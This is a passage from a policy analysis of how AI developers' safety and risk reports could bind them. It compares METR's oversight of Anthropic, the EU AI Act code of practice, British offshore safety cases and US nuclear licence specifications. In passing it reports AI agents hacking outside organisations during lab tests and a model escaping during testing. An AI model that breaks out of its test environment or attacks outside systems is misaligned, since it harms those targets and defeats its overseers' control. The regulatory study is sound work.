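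| Research acceleration, November 5, 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

On October 15, Anthropic announced closer access for a METR team of six. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article for a Japanese news site, the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and has company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about risk, but it can require narrow redactions.

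In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it withheld text that would help people misuse models or that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". For the November assessment, it said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable in a document about the danger of research going too fast, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up Anthropic's work would help competitors speed up theirs. But a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets could give the same reason, and readers cannot tell which motive applies to a particular passage.

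METR could at least tell readers that some evidence was left out and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that its estimate of the acceleration rests largely on material they will not see. METR can check the estimate, and perhaps a regulator with the power to demand the records could too, but everyone else has to decide how far to trust METR.

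SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's reviews should not be trusted very far because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and METR's staff are too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

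METR has not simply approved Anthropic's reports so far. It publicly found the February argument on automated research inadequate, credited the low misalignment risk mainly to the models' limits, and disputed the August claim about acceleration. Its criticism also had some effect. METR (2026) issued an original and an updated review of the February report's section on automated research because Anthropic planned to revise the text. It had also issued two reviews of a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, with an appendix on the differences between them (METR, 2026). This is close to a recorded amendment, although METR kept the record rather than Anthropic. But Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic chose to respond each time and METR could not have forced it to.

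Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the evaluators' work. If this is right, binding Anthropic to the phrase "somewhat likely to be mitigated" would achieve very little, because no observation could show it to be wrong. The eleven-month gap in the classifiers, by contrast, could have been recognised by anyone with the logs, without new methods for measuring risk.

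Redaction also complicates confinement, because outsiders cannot tell whether an argument the developer offers a year later is new or was in the redacted text. Anthropic could address this by giving METR the complete statement on the day it takes effect. METR could then confirm whether a ground was in the statement without revealing the rest, provided it kept its copy even if Anthropic ended its access.

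## The model report under the European Union's AI Act

A developer that signs the European Union's Code of Practice for the most capable AI models promises to tell a regulator why it considers each model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The developer can keep most of this from the public, and the rules let it defend the model later on different grounds.

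### From the law to the report

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". Systemic risk roughly means the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from a model's most advanced abilities. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists four duties. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

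Article 55 doesn't mention a model report. It lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, until a harmonised European standard replaces it. A provider that follows neither has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

*EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants helped develop the code, which the Commission received in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta declined. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Under Commitment 1, providers write a safety framework, and under Commitment 7, they write a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. The code also states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the law, so the Commission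 can find that a provider kept every commitment and still broke Article 55.

### What the provider has to write

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the code cover the report's contents.

| Measure | Required contents |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | How the provider built the model, how people use it, which versions exist, and how the provider intends it to behave |
| 7.2 | The reasons for proceeding |
| 7.3 | The risk analysis and test results, the safeguards and their limitations, and development plans for the next six months |
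| 7.4 | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, and a justification if no outsider took part in the tests |
| 7.5 | Anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as reasoning that people find harder to read |

Two requirements in Measure 7.3 would help a reader check the provider's argument. The provider must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. This helps show whether a model is safe because it lacks a skill or because a filter blocks requests. The provider must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and many more if the AI Office asks. A reviewer can then see whether a "failed" hacking attempt came close to success, which a score alone might not show.

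Measure 7.2 comes closest to a statement of particulars. It requires "a detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The provider must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold", and explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

The justification depends on criteria the provider sets under Measure 4.1. For the main risks, these include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier the model has not reached. The provider must leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and for safeguards that attackers might get around. Suppose a company believes a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 60 per cent of a set of simulated attacks. If better prompting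 could add ten points and further training another ten, the company might treat 40 per cent as its limit. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't set a minimum size.

A failure condition makes a claim easier to check by describing the observation that would defeat it. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could have written that its argument about internal use would fail if the model completed a multi-stage attack without human direction. Anthropic could have written in August that its "low" rating for misalignment would fail once a model could reliably carry out several weeks of research alone. A failure condition also shows how much the conclusion depends on each ground.

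The code does not require the conditions to be measurable, which is a weakness. A provider could write that its justification would fail after "a significant increase in dangerous capabilities", and nobody could tell when that had happened. The provider can also describe the risk itself with a word such as "moderate". Anthropic's phrase "somewhat likely to be mitigated" would probably be acceptable in a model report.

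### What happens when a condition comes true

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include a listed failure condition coming true, a material change in the model's abilities or use, a serious incident or near miss, and a discovery that makes the old tests look unreliable.

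The incident can involve a "similar" model instead of the same one. This matters for the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI was testing both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Even if the unreleased model had no report of its own, the incident seems a good reason to update the reports on similar released models.

When an unexpected event requires an update to the model report, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it. If the provider changes a model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Reports on the most capable models on the market also need an update at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a more capable replacement is less than a month away. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the report changed.

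This is very close to the recorded amendment that a statement of particulars would need. It also resembles the *Chenery* rule for American agencies, because the company must approve the new report through its own governance procedures and cannot leave the new reasons to its lawyers. But a failed condition does not automatically take a model off the market. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and must restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. The signatory makes that determination itself and may rely on a new ground.

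Under Measure 7.7, the provider must give the AI Office the full report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith, but the provider must send an interim version without delay. That version must contain the reasons for proceeding, so the provider cannot release the model first and work out its justification afterwards.

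The public gets much less, because under Measure 10.2 a signatory publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. A group like the Midas Project therefore could not compare a company's later defence with the full report, but the AI Office could, because it would have complete, dated copies. Unlike readers of Anthropic's risk reports, the AI Office would not need to trust the company's account of what it redacted.

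### The Commission's powers since August

The Commission gained enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026, although Hill notes that existing models have an extra year. Article 91, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 91*, lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for using these powers. Evaluators may get access to a model's weights and source code, and to everything the provider's own employees can access. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. METR has had to negotiate its access with Anthropic, whereas the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access.

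The Commission has fewer people than these powers might suggest. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* puts the AI Office's staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists. A panel of 60 independent experts, barred from ties to AI providers, advises the office.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets it ask for safeguards against a systemic risk, but only after its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern. In an urgent case, the procedural rules let the Commission block a model before opening formal proceedings.

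The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must take a provider's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount, but breaking the code is not a separate offence.

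A provider can also face a fine if it "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". These words directly follow the offence of ignoring a request under Article 91, so they may cover only answers to such requests. In that case, a false statement in a report that a signatory sent under the code might not be covered. The Commission could probably avoid this problem by requesting the same information under Article 91, because it could then fine a provider that repeated the false statement in its answer.

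### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has begun to use its powers. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the first formal requests for information on August 29, and lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over the AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Virkkunen said the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

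Formal proceedings had not begun by December 6. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission told Bloomberg it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected a decision to open proceedings in December or January.

Both companies have a possible defence in the Act's exemption for research. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before their release from the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8) excludes them from the scope of the Act. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the break-ins because they happened during tests. Huxiu adds that the Act defines a provider as one that places a model on the market, so a provider's duties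 are hard to apply to an unreleased model.

The argument is good for an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory, but it gets weaker once a company sells the model or uses it widely. Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that, in the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle and the duties that go with it begin with the large pre-training run. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models that companies use only for certain internal processes, but models with systemic risk do not qualify. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) therefore warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house.

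The facts also differ between incidents. The exemption looks less useful for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased model OpenAI was testing with it. Anthropic's January break-in involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which the company released soon afterwards. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the Commission's own reading is not final.

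The model report is due when a model goes on the market, so even if the Commission wins this argument, a company may have no report on a model that escapes during testing months earlier. The general safety framework would apply, but it does not have to give reasons for thinking that particular model is safe.

### Can a provider change its grounds?

Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* shows that the draft rules had allowed only 14. The response can run to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence, and must be "correct, complete and not misleading". The Commission may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline.

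Those limits concern time, length and accuracy. Neither the procedural rules nor the code restricts the provider to the grounds it gave in its model report, so a provider that listed only its filters there could raise customer vetting for the first time in its response.

A provider fined under the Act may get another chance to contest the facts in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In *Knauf Gips v Commission* (2010), a case about a plasterboard cartel, it held that a company may contest facts in court even if it did not contest them before the Commission. The Court has not applied this ruling to the AI Act, but the ruling makes a strict European rule confining companies to the case they made earlier seem unlikely unless legislators write one.

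A new ground might still not help the provider much. Article 55 requires the provider to do certain work, namely to assess and mitigate risks. If a company first thinks of its customer vetting in October, the vetting may help show that the model is safe, but it cannot show that the company assessed the risk properly in March. The Commission could therefore accept the new argument when deciding whether to withdraw the model and reject it when deciding whether to impose a fine. The FTC's reasonable-basis rule works in much the same way, but whether the Commission will reason like this is untested.

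Article 93 lets the Commission hold a provider to a promise more directly. If a provider offers safeguards during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks the promise, or if it closed the case based on misleading information. The provider must act as it described, but it can still argue that the model would be safe without the promised safeguard.

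### Leaving the report flexible, or hardening it

Samwald and colleagues use the code's recitals to explain why it should be flexible. The best ways to make these models safe are still changing, and because AI is developing so quickly, they want readers to interpret the code by its purpose. They also want companies to keep correcting their assessments. Confining companies to the grounds stated in their reports would give them a reason to pad those reports with vague grounds, and to describe their failure conditions so loosely that none could be met.

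A stricter code might also lose signatories. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance in other ways, so a company that disliked confinement could leave the code and negotiate its own method with the Commission. Confinement also raises a fairness problem, because a company could be fined hundreds of millions of euros without being allowed to raise a true defence.

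The case for hardening is that most of the required procedures already exist. Signatories must already write down their reasons and failure conditions, and they can easily add a ground through the changelog when they discover one. Confining a company to its recorded grounds would then hurt it only if it had a new argument and did not record it. The record also becomes more valuable over time. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. By then, it could be very difficult to establish from memory what a company had relied on when it released a model.

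Confining providers entirely to the grounds in their reports seems too strict for a voluntary code, but smaller changes would be worth making. The code could require measurable failure conditions and a fixed deadline for responding when one is met. The procedural rules could require a provider to mark every ground in its defence that was missing from its latest report and explain the omission. The Commission would still have to consider a good new argument for keeping a model on the market, but it would know that the provider had not relied on that argument when releasing the model.

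## British offshore safety cases that operators must follow

The EU's code requires a developer to explain why it thinks a model is safe, but breaking the code is not an offence in itself. Britain is stricter with offshore oil and gas companies. A company may not run a platform until the authorities have accepted its safety case, and it commits a crime if it then fails to follow the procedures in it.

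### Piper Alpha and Lord Cullen's inquiry

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform that Occidental Petroleum ran in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers took a safety valve off one of two pumps and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The night shift did not know that the valve was missing. When the other pump stopped, they started the one without the valve, and the fuel that escaped exploded. The fire then burst the gas pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to other platforms. The disaster killed 167 people.

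The platform had a permit-to-work system, in which the paperwork for each maintenance job should have warned the night shift. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that staff often did not follow the system's written rules. He also found that government inspections had been too superficial to reveal such failings.

Cullen made 106 recommendations in his 1990 report, and the central one was that operators should submit a safety case for each installation. Until then, offshore law had consisted largely of detailed rules about equipment. A company could comply with them without working out how an explosion in one part of a platform might disable the control room, as happened on Piper Alpha. Cullen thought a safety case should above all make the company satisfy itself that its operations were safe. He also wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national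 workplace safety regulator, to take over offshore safety regulation from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production.

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* required operators to follow the health and safety procedures in their accepted cases. Without that duty, a company could have described an excellent permit system in its safety case while its workers ignored the permits. The government replaced the regulations in 2005 and again in 2015, the second time to implement an EU directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico.

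### Getting a case accepted, and changing it

Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator of a new production platform must normally submit its safety case at least six months before starting work. It cannot start until the "competent authority" has accepted the case. For oil and gas, that authority is HSE and a government minister acting jointly. The case must contain "sufficient particulars to demonstrate" that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks and taken suitable measures to control them. Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to get such permission before releasing an AI model.

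HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, which guides inspectors on the previous version of the rules, explains that "demonstrate" means "show" rather than "prove". When HSE, the regulator, accepts a safety case, it makes a professional judgement that the operator has made a reasoned argument, not that the installation is safe. HSE does not verify the contents at this stage, so it regards an intentionally misleading safety case as a serious contravention.

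The operator must also arrange for an independent verifier to examine the parts of the installation whose failure could cause a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent one. The operator must record any reservations the verifier has about its list of these parts. The operator chooses the verifier, but cannot choose someone who would be examining their own work.

Operators must thoroughly review their safety cases at least every five years, and whenever the authority tells them to. They must also revise a case when appropriate. A revision that makes a material change has no effect until the authority accepts it, and the operator normally has to submit it three months in advance. According to official guidance quoted by OEUK, the offshore industry's trade body, a change will probably count as material if it alters the grounds on which the authority accepted the case.

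The British offshore rules come closer to controlling a change of grounds than any of the AI rules do. If an operator has relied on fire walls to protect the crew and now wants to rely on faster evacuation instead, it must first persuade the regulator, much as an American agency must make a new decision if it wants to rely on new reasons. Under the EU's code, the developer itself decides whether a new justification is good enough.

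Three months would be a long wait for an AI developer repairing a safeguard. But the authority can shorten the period, and minor revisions need no acceptance. Under HSE's guidance, an operator can also describe planned changes in advance, with the dates they will take effect. A developer could do the same for routine filter updates by stating in its safety case what each new version must achieve before it replaces the old one.

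The authority can also order the operator to revise its safety case. If it does not accept what the operator submits, it can suspend the safety case, and the operator must then shut the installation down. It can separately prohibit operation if it thinks the measures in the case are insufficient. An operator can appeal to the Secretary of State, but the decision stays in force during the appeal.

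### Regulation 28 and its two defences

Regulation 28 of the 2015 regulations requires the operator to ensure that people follow the procedures and arrangements in the current safety case that may affect health, safety or the environment. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both. The prosecutor does not have to show that the breach hurt anyone or that the operator intended it.

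An operator has two defences and must prove whichever it uses. The first is that following the procedure was not in the best interests of people's health and safety in the particular circumstances, and that there was not enough time to revise the safety case.

Piper Alpha is an example of why operators need this defence. Dozens of men died in the accommodation block, where they had gathered to wait for a helicopter evacuation that smoke and fire made impossible. Many survivors escaped by making their own way to the sea. If a safety case requires the crew to assemble in a place that is filling with smoke, the manager should send them elsewhere, and the law should not punish the company for that.

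The defence doesn't, however, cover an operator that finds a better procedure and has time to revise the case, or a departure that protects only the environment, even though the duty extends to environmental procedures. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could immediately disconnect a monitoring system that attackers were using to steal a model, but could not replace the system with a cheaper one and explain later that the new one was just as good.

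The second defence applies if someone else caused the breach by failing in their legal duty to cooperate on the installation, and the operator took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. This might protect a company whose contractor ignored the permit system despite good training and supervision. The company's own honest mistake is not a defence. If Anthropic had been subject to such a rule and its safety case had described classifiers that screened all relevant traffic, it would have been in breach throughout the eleven-month gap in its screening, even if the cause was innocent.

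Read literally, regulation 28 could make even a minor departure from a safety case an offence, such as holding a weekly check a day late. In its enforcement policy, HSE tells inspectors to act on significant matters, not on oversights or details that pose no serious risk. This is sensible, but it depends on having inspectors who understand the equipment and have no reason to hunt for technical breaches. It would work less well if an AI developer's competitors or disappointed investors could sue over the statements in its safety case.

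The authority can also refuse to accept a case whose measures are too weak, which stops companies from promising too little. HSE tells its inspectors that they should not normally exempt an operator from following its case, and that operators should set realistic limits in the first place. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, but gives no official the power to reject one for being too vague.

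### An operator can still change its argument

Regulation 28 requires an operator to follow its safety case, but does not stop it from later making arguments that the safety case left out. If a safety case describes a water-spray system as the protection against fire in a compressor room, and the operator leaves the system broken for a month, the operator has breached regulation 28. But when a court decides how dangerous the breach was, the operator can still try to persuade it that the room's gas detectors would have given everyone time to leave, even if the safety case never relied on them.

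Conversely, an operator could follow every procedure in its safety case and still have a serious accident because the reasoning behind the procedures was wrong. It would not have breached regulation 28, but it might have broken other safety laws, such as regulation 29. Under that regulation, an operator whose activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident must bring the risk back down, and suspend the activity if necessary.

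Regulation 14 of the 2015 regulations contains a small confinement rule. A company accused of failing in its duties on independent verification can defend itself by showing that someone other than its own employee was at fault and that it took proper care. To use this defence without the court's permission, it must give the prosecutor written notice at least seven clear days before an early hearing, with whatever information it has about that person's identity. Regulation 28 has no such notice requirement. Even under regulation 14, the company only has to disclose its defence shortly before the case is heard, and nothing ties that defence to the reasons it gave years earlier for calling the platform safe.

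### Notices and prosecutions

Prosecutions under regulation 28 seem to be rare. HSE more often serves an improvement notice, an order to fix a breach by a set date. Under HSE's guidance, this is the starting point even for operating without an accepted safety case, although inspectors should also consider prosecution.

A fire on BP's ETAP platform in February 2020 led to one of the clearest notices. The industry news site Energy Voice reported that, according to HSE, the platform's safety case required firewater provision at two auxiliary generators to be available 98 per cent of the time, which allows about seven days a year without it. One generator's pump had been out of action for about eight months, since June 2019. Workers had to put the fire out themselves, which HSE said had placed them "in harm's way". Nobody was injured, but BP evacuated 66 people.

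The 98 per cent figure was a good claim by the standards of most AI safety documents. It was specific, it allowed for some failures, and anyone on the platform with the maintenance records could have checked it. Yet the pump stayed broken for months, and HSE issued its notice only after a fire. Someone has to check such a claim regularly and be able to act on the result.

In other cases, inspectors found the problem before an accident. Energy Voice reported that HSE served Dana Petroleum a notice for failing to comply with the safety case for its Western Isles vessel, because the company could not show that some control room operators were competent to work unsupervised. In 2023, inspectors found that Shell was either not following arrangements for its Shearwater platform or using inappropriate ones. According to Energy Voice, Shell had wrongly assessed some of its independent verifier's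 findings and could not adequately justify discounting them. HSE had found similar problems there the previous August. The press reports do not name the regulation behind any of these three notices, so HSE may have relied on duties other than regulation 28.

*Enforcement Notice No. 33/2019* (2019) cited regulation 7, which requires Petrofac to implement its corporate policy for preventing major accidents, and accused the company of failing to do so. The Midas Project similarly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework, but a public authority made the accusation against Petrofac.

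When HSE does prosecute, it can often use more specific laws. In November 2025, a court in Aberdeen fined Shell £560,000 over a 2017 leak on the Brent Charlie platform (HSE, *Shell UK fined £560,000 following major hydrocarbon release*). A corroded pipe released 200 kg of gas and 1,550 kg of crude oil while 176 people were on board. Shell had installed the pipe as a temporary measure and was due to remove it in 2010. The company pleaded guilty to two charges under separate regulations on fire and explosion. The fine came eight and a half years after the leak, a gap longer than the commercial life of any frontier AI model so far.

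### Whether the regime has reduced accidents

No fire or explosion on a British platform has killed people on the scale of Piper Alpha since the first safety case regulations took effect in 1993. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the regulations work, because such disasters were always rare. If the old rules would have led to one every 25 years on average, the chance of seeing none in the 33 years to 2026 would still have been e^(−33/25), or about 27 per cent.

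Smaller leaks are more informative because they are more common. After the Brent Charlie sentencing, HSE inspector Dozie Azubike said that the industry had reduced its number of hydrocarbon releases, but that in most years there were still several that could have been catastrophic if they had ignited.

It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from safety cases, because other things changed at about the same time. HSE took over offshore regulation, new rules required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, and the fire and explosion regulations followed in 1995. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, complained in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that most papers on the subject gave opinions or advice on writing safety cases, but no data on whether safety cases worked. The effect of regulation 28 alone would be even harder to measure, since Britain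 has never had mandatory offshore safety cases without a duty to follow them.

There is better evidence about where the regime falls short. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations to see how well companies maintained safety-critical equipment. It found wide differences between companies and a good deal of plant in poor condition, even though every installation needed an accepted safety case to operate. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) warned of serious failings in how companies isolate equipment before working on it, the same kind of task that went wrong on Piper Alpha. Scott Templeton, an HSE inspector, said the problem was "not the procedures on paper, it is that people are not following them".

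Operators have had a legal duty to follow their safety cases for more than thirty years, and the regulator still complains that people don't follow procedures. The regime probably made companies look for hazards they would otherwise have missed. It also gave inspectors a written standard to enforce, but that standard does little on a platform where nobody checks whether the work follows it.

### The Nimrod safety case

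On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod maritime patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All fourteen people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to review the loss. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a very hot air duct, in a part of the aircraft with no fire detection or suppression.

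The Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. BAE Systems did most of the work, a project team at the ministry managed it, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open", with work still to do on them, and 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ endorsed the work without properly checking it.

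Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe saw the safety case as paperwork, a severe case of what safety engineers call paper safety. They had little reason to search for unknown dangers or to treat an open hazard as a warning.

The thirty-year record was also less reassuring than it looked, because the aircraft had changed. The original design already had a hot-air duct close to fuel. In the late 1970s, engineers added a cooling system that sent more hot air through the area, and in 1989 they made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature. An AI developer makes a similar inference when it relies on its experience with earlier models, as Anthropic partly did in its August risk report. That experience is relevant, but it provides the least evidence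 about whatever is new in the latest model.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the organisation's own staff produce them. Greenblatt prefers risk reports to safety cases because of a similar worry that people will start from the conclusion that a system is safe.

A duty like regulation 28 would probably not have saved the aircraft. The main fault was in its design, so the crew could have followed every procedure and still been in danger. Confinement might have stopped the ministry from finding a better argument after the crash, but that would have been too late to save the fourteen people who died.

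A statement of particulars could have done more while BAE was still writing the safety case. BAE would have had to state a ground for the area around the duct, such as "fuel cannot reach the duct" or "the duct never gets hot enough to ignite fuel". An engineer could have tested either claim by examining the aircraft and its operating temperatures. If BAE had not finished the analysis, it would have had to leave the entry blank, and a blank on a short list is easier to notice than an open hazard deep in a long report.

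But someone would have had to refuse a list with blanks in it. QinetiQ and the ministry's project team could both have done so, and either could have found the open hazards by reading BAE's reports carefully. People who were sure the Nimrod was safe might also have filled every blank with "thirty years of safe service", which was specific and easy to confirm but gave almost no information about the duct. Binding particulars would therefore probably have recorded the fault without exposing it, unless the rules had required a separate ground for each hazard and an outsider had inspected the aircraft.

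## Binding limits in American reactor licences

Britain requires an offshore operator to follow all the safety procedures in its safety case. American nuclear regulation is more selective about what it makes binding. A company that wants to run a reactor writes a safety analysis report, which often fills many volumes, and draws from it a much shorter set of technical specifications. These become part of the operating licence, and the company cannot change them without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It has more freedom to change what the report describes.

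### One argument in two documents

In the safety analysis report, the company describes the plant and calculates whether it would withstand accidents that might happen there. The technical specifications preserve the conditions that those calculations depend on. For example, if engineers assumed that a cooling pump would start when needed, a specification may require the company to keep the pump in working order and test it. Section 50.36 of the NRC's regulations (eCFR, *Technical specifications*) requires the specifications to be based on the safety analysis report, though the NRC may add others.

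The company must also submit a summary of its reasons for most of the specifications, but this summary "shall not become part of the technical specifications". The licence therefore binds the company to the limits but does not confine it to the reasons it gave for them. A company that exceeds a pressure limit has broken its licence even if it can show that the reactor was safe for another reason. It can still offer that reason when the NRC decides how serious the violation was.

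If a licence has no designated specifications, section 50.36 treats the entire safety analysis report as the specifications. A similar default would give an AI developer a good reason to write a short list of particulars, because otherwise every sentence of its safety case would bind the developer.

### From a calculation to a shutdown

The table shows the main categories of specification, with examples from the NRC's standard specifications for the BWR/4, a family of General Electric reactors. The exact figures vary between plants. Pressures are in pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure.

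| Category | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | A value the reactor must not exceed, because a barrier against radioactive release might fail | Pressure of 1,325 at the top of the reactor vessel |
| Limiting safety system setting | The point at which automatic protection acts, early enough to keep the reactor within its safety limit | Automatic shutdown at about 1,050 |
| Limiting condition for operation | The minimum equipment or performance needed to run safely | Pressure no higher than 1,020 |
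| Surveillance requirement | A test, calibration or inspection | A pressure check every 12 hours |
| Design features | Materials and layout that affect safety | The material in the control rods |
| Administrative controls | Organisation, procedures, records and reports | Minimum staffing |

The pressure figures derive from the vessel's design pressure of 1,250. The engineering code for such vessels permits a brief surge to 110 per cent of that, or 1,375. Pressure is higher at the bottom of the system than at the top, where staff measure it, so the safety limit at the top is lower, at 1,325. NRC training material uses the same number to explain how specifications follow from the safety analysis. If the company's analysis uses a maximum pressure of 1,325, the licence will contain that limit.

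Engineers then calculate what would happen if valves suddenly shut off the flow of steam out of the reactor. Pressure would rise until relief valves opened, and the peak would depend partly on the starting pressure. The calculation assumes a starting pressure of 1,020, so the staff must keep the pressure at or below that level while the reactor is running. If a check shows it is too high, they have 15 minutes to lower it. If they can't, they must shut the reactor down within 12 hours.

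At 1,030 the vessel would be far from bursting, but the company's calculation would no longer cover the reactor, so the company must restore the conditions the calculation assumed or shut the reactor down. If the pressure exceeds 1,325, the company must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC and investigate the cause, and it cannot restart until the NRC agrees.

Other operating conditions concern equipment. In a 1980 letter to reactor operators, the NRC explained that these conditions generally require all the redundant parts of a safety system to work, so that a single failure does not disable the system. When one of two pumps breaks, the company no longer meets the condition, but the other pump can still cool the reactor, so the specifications can often allow hours or days for repairs.

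An AI developer could use the same sequence for a filter. If its safety case assumes that the filter stops 95 per cent of a standard set of attacks, it could promise to run that set every week, to repair the filter within a day if the score falls below 95 per cent, and to suspend public access if the repair fails. A low score would then require a repair but would not itself break the promise, so the developer could commit to a precise figure with less risk of breach.

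### Changing the plant and changing the licence

Reactors run for decades, and their staff constantly replace parts and revise procedures. Section 50.59, set out in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets a company change what it described in its safety analysis report without asking the NRC, unless the change requires a new specification or meets any of eight criteria.

Four of the criteria cover changes that would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of accidents the company has already analysed, or the likelihood or consequences of malfunctions in important equipment. Two cover changes that could cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result. The company also needs approval if a change would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactivity, or depart from a method of analysis the company used in the report. When the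 company decides that a change does not need approval, it must record its reasons, and it must send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years.

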